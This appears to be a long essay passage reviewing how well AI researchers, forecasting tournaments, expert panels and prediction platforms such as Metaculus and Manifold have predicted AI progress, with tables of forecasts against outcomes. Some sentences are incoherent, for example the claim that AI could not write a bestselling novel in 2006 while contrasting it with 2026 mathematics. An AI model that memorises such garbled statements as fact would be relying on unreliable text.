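| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | Within reach of the systems of 2025 and 2026 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, and think of them too | 2066 | Partly done in 2026 |

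AI became able to write a history essay almost exactly when the surveyed researchers had predicted. Levermore had marked the task as not done, but soon accepted that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot could do it.

Respondents were most wrong about mathematics. They gave AI only a 10 percent chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2031, which looks far too cautious after AI's olympiad results in 2025. AI's proofs in 2026 would be publishable in any journal, 40 years before the median date forecast for that milestone. The milestone is not fully met, however, because the survey's wording also requires AI to produce such theorems routinely and to come up with the statements itself, and people still chose the famous problems.

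The 2023 survey did no better, though it came after GPT-4. Its respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem "without more input from humans" within 27 years. OpenAI's agents did so after three years, with Navier–Stokes. The Riemann proof fits the condition less well because Alpöge steered the search.

Respondents in 2023 also expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve such a problem or prove publishable theorems. AI managed the mathematics in 2026 but could not write a bestselling novel in 2006, so the predicted 20-year gap was wrong.

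The later surveys appear to have been worse than the 2016 one, even on easy tasks. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 group for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared. The date for simple Python code moved from 2026 to about 2027, although OpenAI's Codex model could already write such code when respondents answered. This is partly an artefact, because the fitted curves begin on the day of the survey and can't place a task in the past. But it also suggests that many researchers don't follow progress outside their own specialities, and that the 2016 group's good score was partly luck.

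### The people who did not answer

Only 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If the other 85 percent expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an average of ten years later than the respondents did, a survey of everyone contacted would have given a date eight or nine years later. The usual suspicion is that people who are excited or worried about general AI are more likely to reply, as the AGI conference group was in 2012.

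AI Impacts replies that the response rate is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26 percent, and the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was only about 10 percent. A large survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4 percent. This answers the charge of sloppiness, but a sample can be biased even when the response rate is normal.

The paper's other arguments against selection bias are stronger. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most of those invited could not tell that the survey would ask about extinction or machines that outperform humans. About 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because the questions annoyed them. Only 7.6 percent said they had thought a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence might arrive, too few to have dominated the result.

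The team also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to reply, but citation counts made no significant difference to the dates respondents gave. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and respondents who had taken their first degree there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. A more representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date, not a later one as critics suspect.

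The share of people working in industry was only 61 percent as high among respondents as among non-respondents. This could still matter because company researchers see new systems before release, so the results of a survey that under-represents them may lag behind actual progress.

The measured differences between groups suggest that the choice of sample shifts the dates by a few years at most, while a change of wording moved the HLMI date by 17 years. The questions are therefore a bigger reason to doubt these dates than the sample is. AI Impacts itself lists experts' "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions first among the survey's weaknesses.

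### Why near dates can hold while far ones move

Researchers may be about as wrong, proportionally, over short periods as over long ones, which would help reconcile the good score for 2016 with the 13-year revision of 2023. That revision cut the expected wait for HLMI from 37 years to 24, a factor of about 1.5. The same factor would move a task six years away by only two years, and few people would notice.

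Researchers also have more evidence about near-term tasks. In 2016 many of the 32 tasks were already research problems with published results, so a specialist could judge how far the best system had to go. There was no partly working HLMI to measure, so respondents had to guess which methods would matter, and the answers from 2012 and 2013 suggest they were not good at that. They also have little chance to learn from their errors, because no one finds out after five years that their date for HLMI was wrong.

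The definition of HLMI is a further problem because it requires every task, so the date depends on whichever task takes longest. In Levermore's count, early success in coding made up for late success in robotics, and the total was right. But an early proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not bring HLMI forward if robots still couldn't fold laundry. Researchers could be right about 30 of 32 tasks and still get the date of HLMI wrong by decades if the other two turned out to be the hardest.

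## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels with scored questions

AI Impacts paid researchers to answer its questions, whether or not their answers proved right. The organisers of forecasting tournaments score the answers, often pay for accuracy, and write down beforehand how they will settle each question. Since 2021 they have put questions about AI to professional forecasters as well as researchers. Both groups have mostly underestimated how well AI systems would score on standard tests, known as benchmarks.

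### A record broken on the last day

In August 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt and his research group commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate probabilities, competed for $5,000 on each benchmark. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had built. The best system at the time solved 6.9 percent of them.

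Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2, video clips | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, pictures altered to mislead the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

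The forecasters had not expected a MATH score above 50 percent until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high. The only disappointing result was for resistance to misleading pictures, a weakness that JASON had illustrated with its panda example in 2017.

Hypermind's website limited how uncertain a forecast could be, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but does not explain the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit from Samotsvety, a team with a strong record. Samotsvety gave only about a 25 percent chance that any system would score above 50 percent by 2026.

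Google's model, Minerva, raised the record from about 7 percent to 50.3 percent in a result published, by coincidence, on 30 June, the day of the deadline. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been an overestimate. A contest with one deadline a year can't fairly score forecasts of a record that rises in jumps, but the forecasters had still given almost no probability to a jump.

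One of Steinhardt's readers suggested that the forecasters might have allowed for faster progress if they had looked at how scores on earlier benchmarks changed soon after publication. The best score on LAMBADA, a language test, had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. The reader thought, admittedly in hindsight, that even a score of 80 percent on MATH had deserved more than a 5 percent chance.

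Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and published his reasons. He listed possible improvements, such as larger models and better ways to get a model to reason in steps, and estimated how many points each would add, but he forgot that larger models usually get more training data too. The record on MATH reached 69.6 percent, close to the middle of his range, and the MMLU result was also well inside the range he gave for it.

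Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU score. Their median forecast was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already give about 74 percent. They could have avoided part of that error by reading recent papers.

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) concludes that experts forecast better when they write down numbers and have some incentive to be right than when they talk in hallways. He was judging his own forecasts on two questions. Most institutional statements about general AI since 2000 are more like the hallway talk, because nobody asked for a number or kept score.

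### The Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting tournaments on mostly short-run questions. Over four months, participants made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They had incentives to be accurate and to offer arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

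By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematics olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
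| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the chance a forecaster gave to progress at least as fast as what occurred, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent and average about 50. With four independent questions, an average as low as the superforecasters' would occur about once in a thousand tries, and one as low as the experts' about once in 25. But the questions were not independent, because better language models helped with all four, and this makes such low averages more likely. Bad luck could plausibly explain the experts' result, but it is a much less convincing explanation for the superforecasters'.

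Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, where the experts were further off. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both areas, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI. Their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general optimism about technology in their own fields, as well as knowledge of AI.

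Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but not enough to show an advantage over the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which did not happen. Simple rules are hard to beat on such questions, but they may not have done well on the MATH benchmark, where the record score rose sevenfold in one day.

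The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future deserved trust. They found no significant link between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so neither sceptics nor worriers about AI catastrophe can claim on this evidence to be better forecasters. The test was crude, though, because most of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and someone who is good at predicting the price of hydrogen may have no special insight into AI.

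### The tournament's dates for general AI

One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timelines with the institute, superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance by 2030, 20.5 percent by 2050 and about 75 percent by 2100. The AI experts, of whom there were only five, gave 9, 46 and 87 percent for the same years.

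On a separate question, superforecasters and experts from all fields estimated when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn an old video game in under 100 hours of play. The median estimate was 2060 among the superforecasters and 2046 among the experts.

In a follow-up survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, lower than the 20.5 percent that a smaller group had given for 2050. The later survey defined AGI more strictly. AI had to be able to replace human labour fully and at low cost, or change the economy as profoundly as that would.

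The participants also knew the main reasons to doubt their forecasts. Their teams noted that AI had often reached milestones earlier than experts predicted, and one team wrote that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". Against this, teams cited about 75 years of optimistic predictions and the view that deep learning would need a further breakthrough. The long history of failed predictions was a reasonable argument against early AGI, but it was of little use for predicting the next year's test scores.

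### A panel that answers every month

The same institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and asks the same people new questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them. They include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and more than a thousand members of the public answer the same questions.

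Panellists see background information, past data and the resolution criteria before they answer. For a quantity such as a test score, they give a middle estimate and the values they think it has a 25 percent and a 75 percent chance of falling below. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Because the same people stay on the panel, the organisers can tell whether forecasts moved because panellists changed their minds or because different people answered, which was harder in the AI Impacts series.

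The panel's early forecasts on coding soon looked too low. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

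A reader's comment below that article makes the miss look smaller. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six, and a high score by chance is more likely still because the question counts the best score by any model. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but five solved problems are weak evidence that they were wrong by years.

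Within weeks, AI also came close to the panel's forecast for time horizons. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Huxiu reported only 70 minutes for GPT-6 Astra in September, so the two figures may not come from the same test.

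### Why a bad forecast may get a good score

In the summer of 2025, the panel's median forecast gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, rising to 20 percent for 2030 and 60 percent for 2040. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, more than a year before the first deadline.

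The question resolves as "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. The institute's own prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a co-author of the LEAP paper, concludes from these rules that a "yes" by 2027 would need a solution published before the end of 2025, and he gives a "yes" by that date a 2 percent chance.

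The Clay Mathematics Institute has kept to its timetable. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the problem has "apparently been settled" and calls the evaluation process "deliberately unhurried". A Europa Press headline, *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026), says the institute will consider whether the solution depended crucially on earlier findings. On 4 December, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) described the Riemann proof as a moment of "enormous historic significance", but said that reaching rigorous human understanding would be arduous.

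If the answer for 2027 is "no", a 10 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01 and Mayland's 2 percent gets 0.0004, both close to perfect. A "yes" is barely possible, because LEAP's written rule requires a report that a solution has been found but does not say that anyone must have won the prize. The Clay institute could announce in 2027 that it considers a proof correct, and LEAP's organisers would have to decide whether that was enough. If the AI had only assisted, most of a panel of five mathematicians would also have to agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have happened without AI.

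Because of the two-year rule, a panellist who felt certain that AI would solve a problem in 2026 could still have answered 2 percent. The panellists' written reasons are better evidence of what they believed about AI. Many who gave low forecasts cited the rule, and many others thought AI could not produce the necessary ideas.

Panellists also differed in how they treated a company's claim. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year or a year and a half. According to LEAP, high forecasters treated this as strong evidence, while low forecasters mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. It was the biggest influence on Mayland, who gave 40 percent for 2030, twice the panel's median. The first solution came from OpenAI rather than DeepMind, about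 two months after the end of Hassabis's range. In this case, the company's interest in sounding optimistic was a poor reason to ignore its claim.

### When 23 percent is not a probability

For the panel's most quoted result, Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each description as the best match. The average answers were 28 percent for slow and 23 percent for rapid, which leaves 49 percent for moderate. The question did not ask for probabilities, but the first version of the paper reported these figures as chances, stating that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario.

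Critics, including a writer who uses the name titotal, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panellist is certain that 23 percent will vote for "rapid" in 2030. Another thinks there is a 23 percent chance of progress so dramatic that everybody votes for "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. Both could answer 23, though only the second thinks "rapid" has any chance of winning the vote. The organisers accepted the criticism and reworded both the paper and the launch post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

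Using a vote was sensible because no instrument measures the general level of AI progress, and a later vote provides a result for scoring the forecasts. But the first version also used the result to argue that most of the panel rejected AI company leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The vote shares support this claim less well than answers to a direct question about dates would have.

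The scenarios are hard to match to a single outcome because each combines several capabilities. In the rapid one, an AI system can write a prize-winning novel and run a film studio, research that used to take years takes days, weeks or months, and household robots can do the dishes and fix the plumbing. If AI had automated most research by 2030 but robots still could not fix plumbing, panellists might well disagree about which scenario to choose. Even the slow scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Panellists who expected less than that had to choose "slow" because there was no lower option.

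### What the 2050 date means

In the spring of 2026, the panel answered a direct question about AGI. AGI here meant a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

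Experts gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, they gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of about 40 percent by 2050. If the chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50 percent in about 2057, seven years later than the 2050 date that assumes AGI arrives this century. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two questions.

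LEAP's date is also ten years later than the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, even though HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. AI improved enormously between the two forecasts, so the gap probably comes from who was asked and how the questions were worded, not from experts becoming more sceptical. For instance, LEAP's question resolves only when half of a panel agrees that a system meets the definition, which could happen some time after one first does.

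Repeated answers from the same people are a better guide to changes of opinion, and this panel's answers moved slightly towards greater impact. The panel twice rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on a scale of past technologies, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups by about half.

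All of these answers came before AI had solved a Millennium problem. The next two waves covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions about catastrophes and cybercrime. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers June and July 2026 and describes questions about the effects of slow or rapid progress, such as how long Americans would live.

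### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, ran a survey about 2025 that attracted a very different group. It recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. The research group Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior and unusual in believing that general AI was close. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that it would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction.

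| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
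| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

On benchmarks, this is a much better record than the Persuasion Tournament's, with errors in both directions. But these forecasters were looking only a year ahead, and many answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the reported FrontierMath record from 2 to about 24 percent while the survey was open. Forecasts made before the announcement were well below the final result, and those made after it were somewhat above. The median of 40 percent was nearly perfect partly because it combined the two groups.

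People who gave the earliest dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) did not forecast benchmarks better than the rest. Those who expected it after 2030 scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the Persuasion Tournament, short-run accuracy also did not show whose long-run views were right.

Respondents could also give ranges they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, 70 to 87 percent of these ranges contained it, which is good calibration. On revenue, only 58 percent did.

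The survey gave a starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's sales in August 2024, but the three companies' total by December was probably about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. These respondents underestimated revenue growth, but some overestimated public concern, expecting job losses and safety fears to alarm the public within the year.

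The forecasters also underestimated AI's capabilities in biology. The survey asked about the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models, and the median forecast gave a 30 percent chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. A question about persuasion could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category from its ratings in April 2025. Any forecast that depends on a company's own measurements carries this risk.

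Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews one forecaster's predictions from that January. By early March, the forecast for time horizons already looked clearly too conservative. By the middle of the year, a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed, though the case was ambiguous on closer inspection.

### Test scores and useful work

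Someone who doubts that general AI is near can accept all these results and still argue that benchmarks do not measure general ability. Benchmark tasks are usually short and, like proofs, easy for a computer to check, unlike most jobs. Epoch AI makes this point about RE-Bench, whose problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A system could do very well on RE-Bench and still be unable to automate AI research.

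Scores can also rise for reasons other than ability. Developers target tests they like to advertise, such as SWE-bench Verified, and a model can sometimes guess a FrontierMath answer from an informal argument without solving the problem properly. Access to tools can raise scores too. In the summer of 2023, the MATH record was 69.6 percent under Steinhardt's rules, which did not allow calculators. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code soon reached 84.3 percent.

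Forecasters who agree about next year's benchmark scores can disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that general AI is several decades away. An important difference between them is how much progress towards general AI they think a higher benchmark score represents.

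This is a good objection to treating a missed benchmark forecast as proof that AGI dates are too late. The forecasts themselves were still wrong, because the organisers had asked about scores. The same standard applies to people who said a test was far beyond current methods, since that was also a claim about the test.

The AI Digest group overestimated public concern about AI but underestimated AI revenue by almost half. If benchmarks exaggerated how useful AI was becoming, one would expect forecasters who were right about scores to overestimate AI's effects on the world. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become impressive as fast as people with early dates for general AI predict, but useful only as fast as people with late dates predict. Revenue is the best evidence against his claim about usefulness, but it is imperfect because companies may pay for tools they are only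 trying out, and $30 billion in revenue is still tiny next to what employers spend on office work.

Better tests would use longer and messier tasks, but those are harder to turn into questions with clear answers. Greg Burnham argued in May 2026, in a piece listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page, that designers of reasoning tests must now give up at least one of four things: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and problems on which human experts still beat AI.

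LEAP avoids some of this by asking directly about the world, though the data are often poor. Its median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030. Murphy and colleagues had shown the panel a current level of 2 percent, from an early version of a study. A later version implied about 4 percent. A panellist who expected a ninefold rise would have answered 18 percent based on the first figure and about 37 percent based on the second.

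Self-driving taxis provided roughly 0.3 percent of American ride-hailing trips when the panel began, and the median expert expected that share to be 7.3 percent in 2027. Mayland expected 2.2 percent, because companies have to build the cars and satisfy regulators city by city, however good the software becomes.

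## Records of public forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Public platforms let anyone forecast on any day, whereas tournaments and panels pick their forecasters and question them at set times. The platforms therefore have a running record, going back to January 2020, of what their users thought about general AI. Some of their shorter-term questions about AI have also resolved, which makes it possible to score users' forecasts on them.

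### How opinions become a number

Metaculus users make forecasts without betting. They give a probability for a yes-or-no question, and for a date they draw a curve showing how likely each period is. The site combines these forecasts into a Community Prediction, which gives more weight to recent ones. For years it also calculated a Metaculus Prediction, using a private formula that favoured users with good records. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes results in which Metaculus's professional forecasters did better than the crowd, and ordinary AI models had nearly caught up with it by May 2026.

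Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money called mana. Traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. If a share that pays 1 costs 0.31, the price implies a 31 percent chance. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to gain by buying, which pushes the price up. On its page for *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, Manifold claims that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. That figure covers every topic on the site, and most of them have little to do with AGI.

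Kalshi and Polymarket work in much the same way but use real money, which gives people a stronger reason to look for mistakes in the price. It also lets insiders profit from what they know. The Information reports that companies are rushing to stop employees from betting on confidential information.

### Two questions about general AI

Metaculus has two main AGI questions, a weaker one from January 2020 and a stronger one from that August. In early December 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed a median of 15 April 2030 for the stronger question, so the crowd thought AGI was as likely to arrive before that date as after it.

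Old copies of the site's pages and other people's notes record its past forecasts. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) recorded an early date for the weaker question, and Longterm Wiki kept a copy of the stronger one. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noted the stronger question's median four days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

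| Date of forecast | Weaker question | Stronger question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 | About 2070 | Lifeboat Foundation; 80,000 Hours |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | | Lifeboat Foundation |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| February 2026 | | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
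| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| 4 September 2026 | | February 2033 | AI Futures Project |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |

The well-known forty-year fall in the median forecast date for general AI had ended by February 2025. Since then, the median for the stronger definition of general AI has moved more than three years later and then back again. It is now eleven days later than it was 22 months ago, although AI has solved two Millennium problems in the meantime.

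Forecasts on the weaker question look worse. From July 2023 to June 2026, the median date stayed about two years away, moving 29 months later over 35 months. Two median dates have already passed, January 2026 and 18 October 2025, the second of which a trader recorded in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. These misses overlap so much that they count as little more than one miss. Still, the crowd's dates on this question were too early in the same years that forecasters elsewhere expected benchmark scores too late. The exact resolution terms explain much of this.

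### What keeps the questions open

The weaker question comes from a Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and sets four conditions for a single system:

- pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
- get at least 90 percent on sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
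- beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, reading the pages as images, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers;
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Current models can almost certainly pass the pronoun and math tests, but they have probably trained on far more than ten SAT papers, and companies rarely disclose their training data. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a general model could also learn the game if someone set it up properly. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the imitation test is the hardest condition because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge can ask for something that the model's maker forbids, and even a polite refusal reveals the machine. The question may therefore stay open mainly because of undisclosed training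 data, safety rules and a lack of people willing to run the tests.

The stronger question has stricter rules, and Manifold's play-money copy, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, uses the same ones. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio. It must average 90 percent on MMLU, with at least 75 percent in every subject, and solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It must also be able to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.

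Models have averaged over 90 percent on MMLU, though that doesn't guarantee 75 percent in all 57 subjects. The programming condition looks easy for systems that now write most of the code at leading laboratories. The April 2030 date is therefore largely a forecast of when a robot will be able to assemble the model car and when someone will organise the two-hour imitation test. A system could meet the stronger conditions and still fail the weaker ones, because only the weaker question limits the number of SAT papers in the training data.

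### The record on questions with answers

In 2023 two Metaculus staff members, Mühlbacher and Scoblic, scored all 152 AI questions that had resolved on the site. Of these, 64 were yes-or-no questions and 88 asked for a number or date. On the yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction had 0.182.

An earlier analysis of fewer questions had called the crowd's performance "near chance", because answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. Mühlbacher and Scoblic reply that hard questions produce poor scores even for perfect forecasters. A forecaster who correctly gives events a 30 percent chance scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. When Mühlbacher and Scoblic simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd on the same 64 questions, it scored worse than the real crowd's 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. With only 64 questions, the data can't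 show whether the crowd was well or badly calibrated.

Their baselines are easy to beat. If 30 percent of such questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who knows only that rate and answers 30 percent every time also scores 0.21. The crowd did better on questions about numbers and dates. The score for those questions averages the Brier score over every possible cut-off. The crowd scored 0.096, while spreading probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172.

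*Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* reports that the Community Prediction scores 0.126 across all topics, but warns that averages differ enormously between categories. The site's general accuracy is therefore weak evidence for its AGI date, since it also reflects forecasts on subjects such as elections and epidemics. The gap between AI and all topics together is wider for forecasts made further ahead. By the site's own figures, community forecasts made a year before the question resolved scored 0.145 on all topics but 0.254 on AI, which is no better than a coin flip. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 on the same AI questions, but there were only 13 of them.

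These scores do not measure whether the crowd expected too much or too little. In 2021 the forecaster Charles Dillon found weak signs that the crowd expected AI to progress faster than it did. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions for a Metaculus tournament with prize money. In June 2023 it published an analysis of the 69 that had clear answers, testing whether those answers fell evenly across the crowd's forecast ranges, as they should if the crowd is unbiased.

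Over the whole set, the crowd's errors cancelled out, because it had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, though that could be chance. One reading is that AI got better at tests faster than it changed the world. According to the analysis, this is doubtful because several of the other measures had little to do with AI progress. One was the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

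Even with prize money on offer, the forecasts earned an average log score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that reflects no knowledge scores zero. Questions with more forecasters did no better than those with fewer, so the AGI question's 1,900 forecasters don't necessarily make its forecast more reliable.

### One proof, several answers

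The Millennium Prize Problems gave the platforms a rare test on something that many people thought was decades away. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 38 percent chance of "yes" on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). On a linked question, users expected the next solution by anyone in September 2031, with a 25 percent chance of one by October 2028. If the two answers are independent, they imply roughly a 10 percent chance of an AI solution by October 2028, which is close to what LEAP's experts thought. Only 21 people had answered the question about the Riemann hypothesis, and their combined forecast was December 2059.

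Some traders extrapolated from past progress. In Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved*, one estimated a 9 percent chance of another solution before 2030, because 500 years of combined work on the problems had produced only one. Someone else replied that Navier–Stokes "looks like it might fall this decade". Extrapolation is sensible as long as the people and tools applied to the problems stay about the same, but these changed.

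Other forecasts mostly reflect thin trading. On one day in July 2025, Manifold had two markets, each with about fifty traders, whose titles differed only in capitalization. Traders in *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 55 percent to the years 2025 to 2029. Those in *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave the same period 31 percent. The first market dated a solution by its peer-reviewed paper and the second by its preprint, which usually comes out sooner, so the second should have had the higher figure.

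Then OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, and the rules began to matter more than the forecasts.

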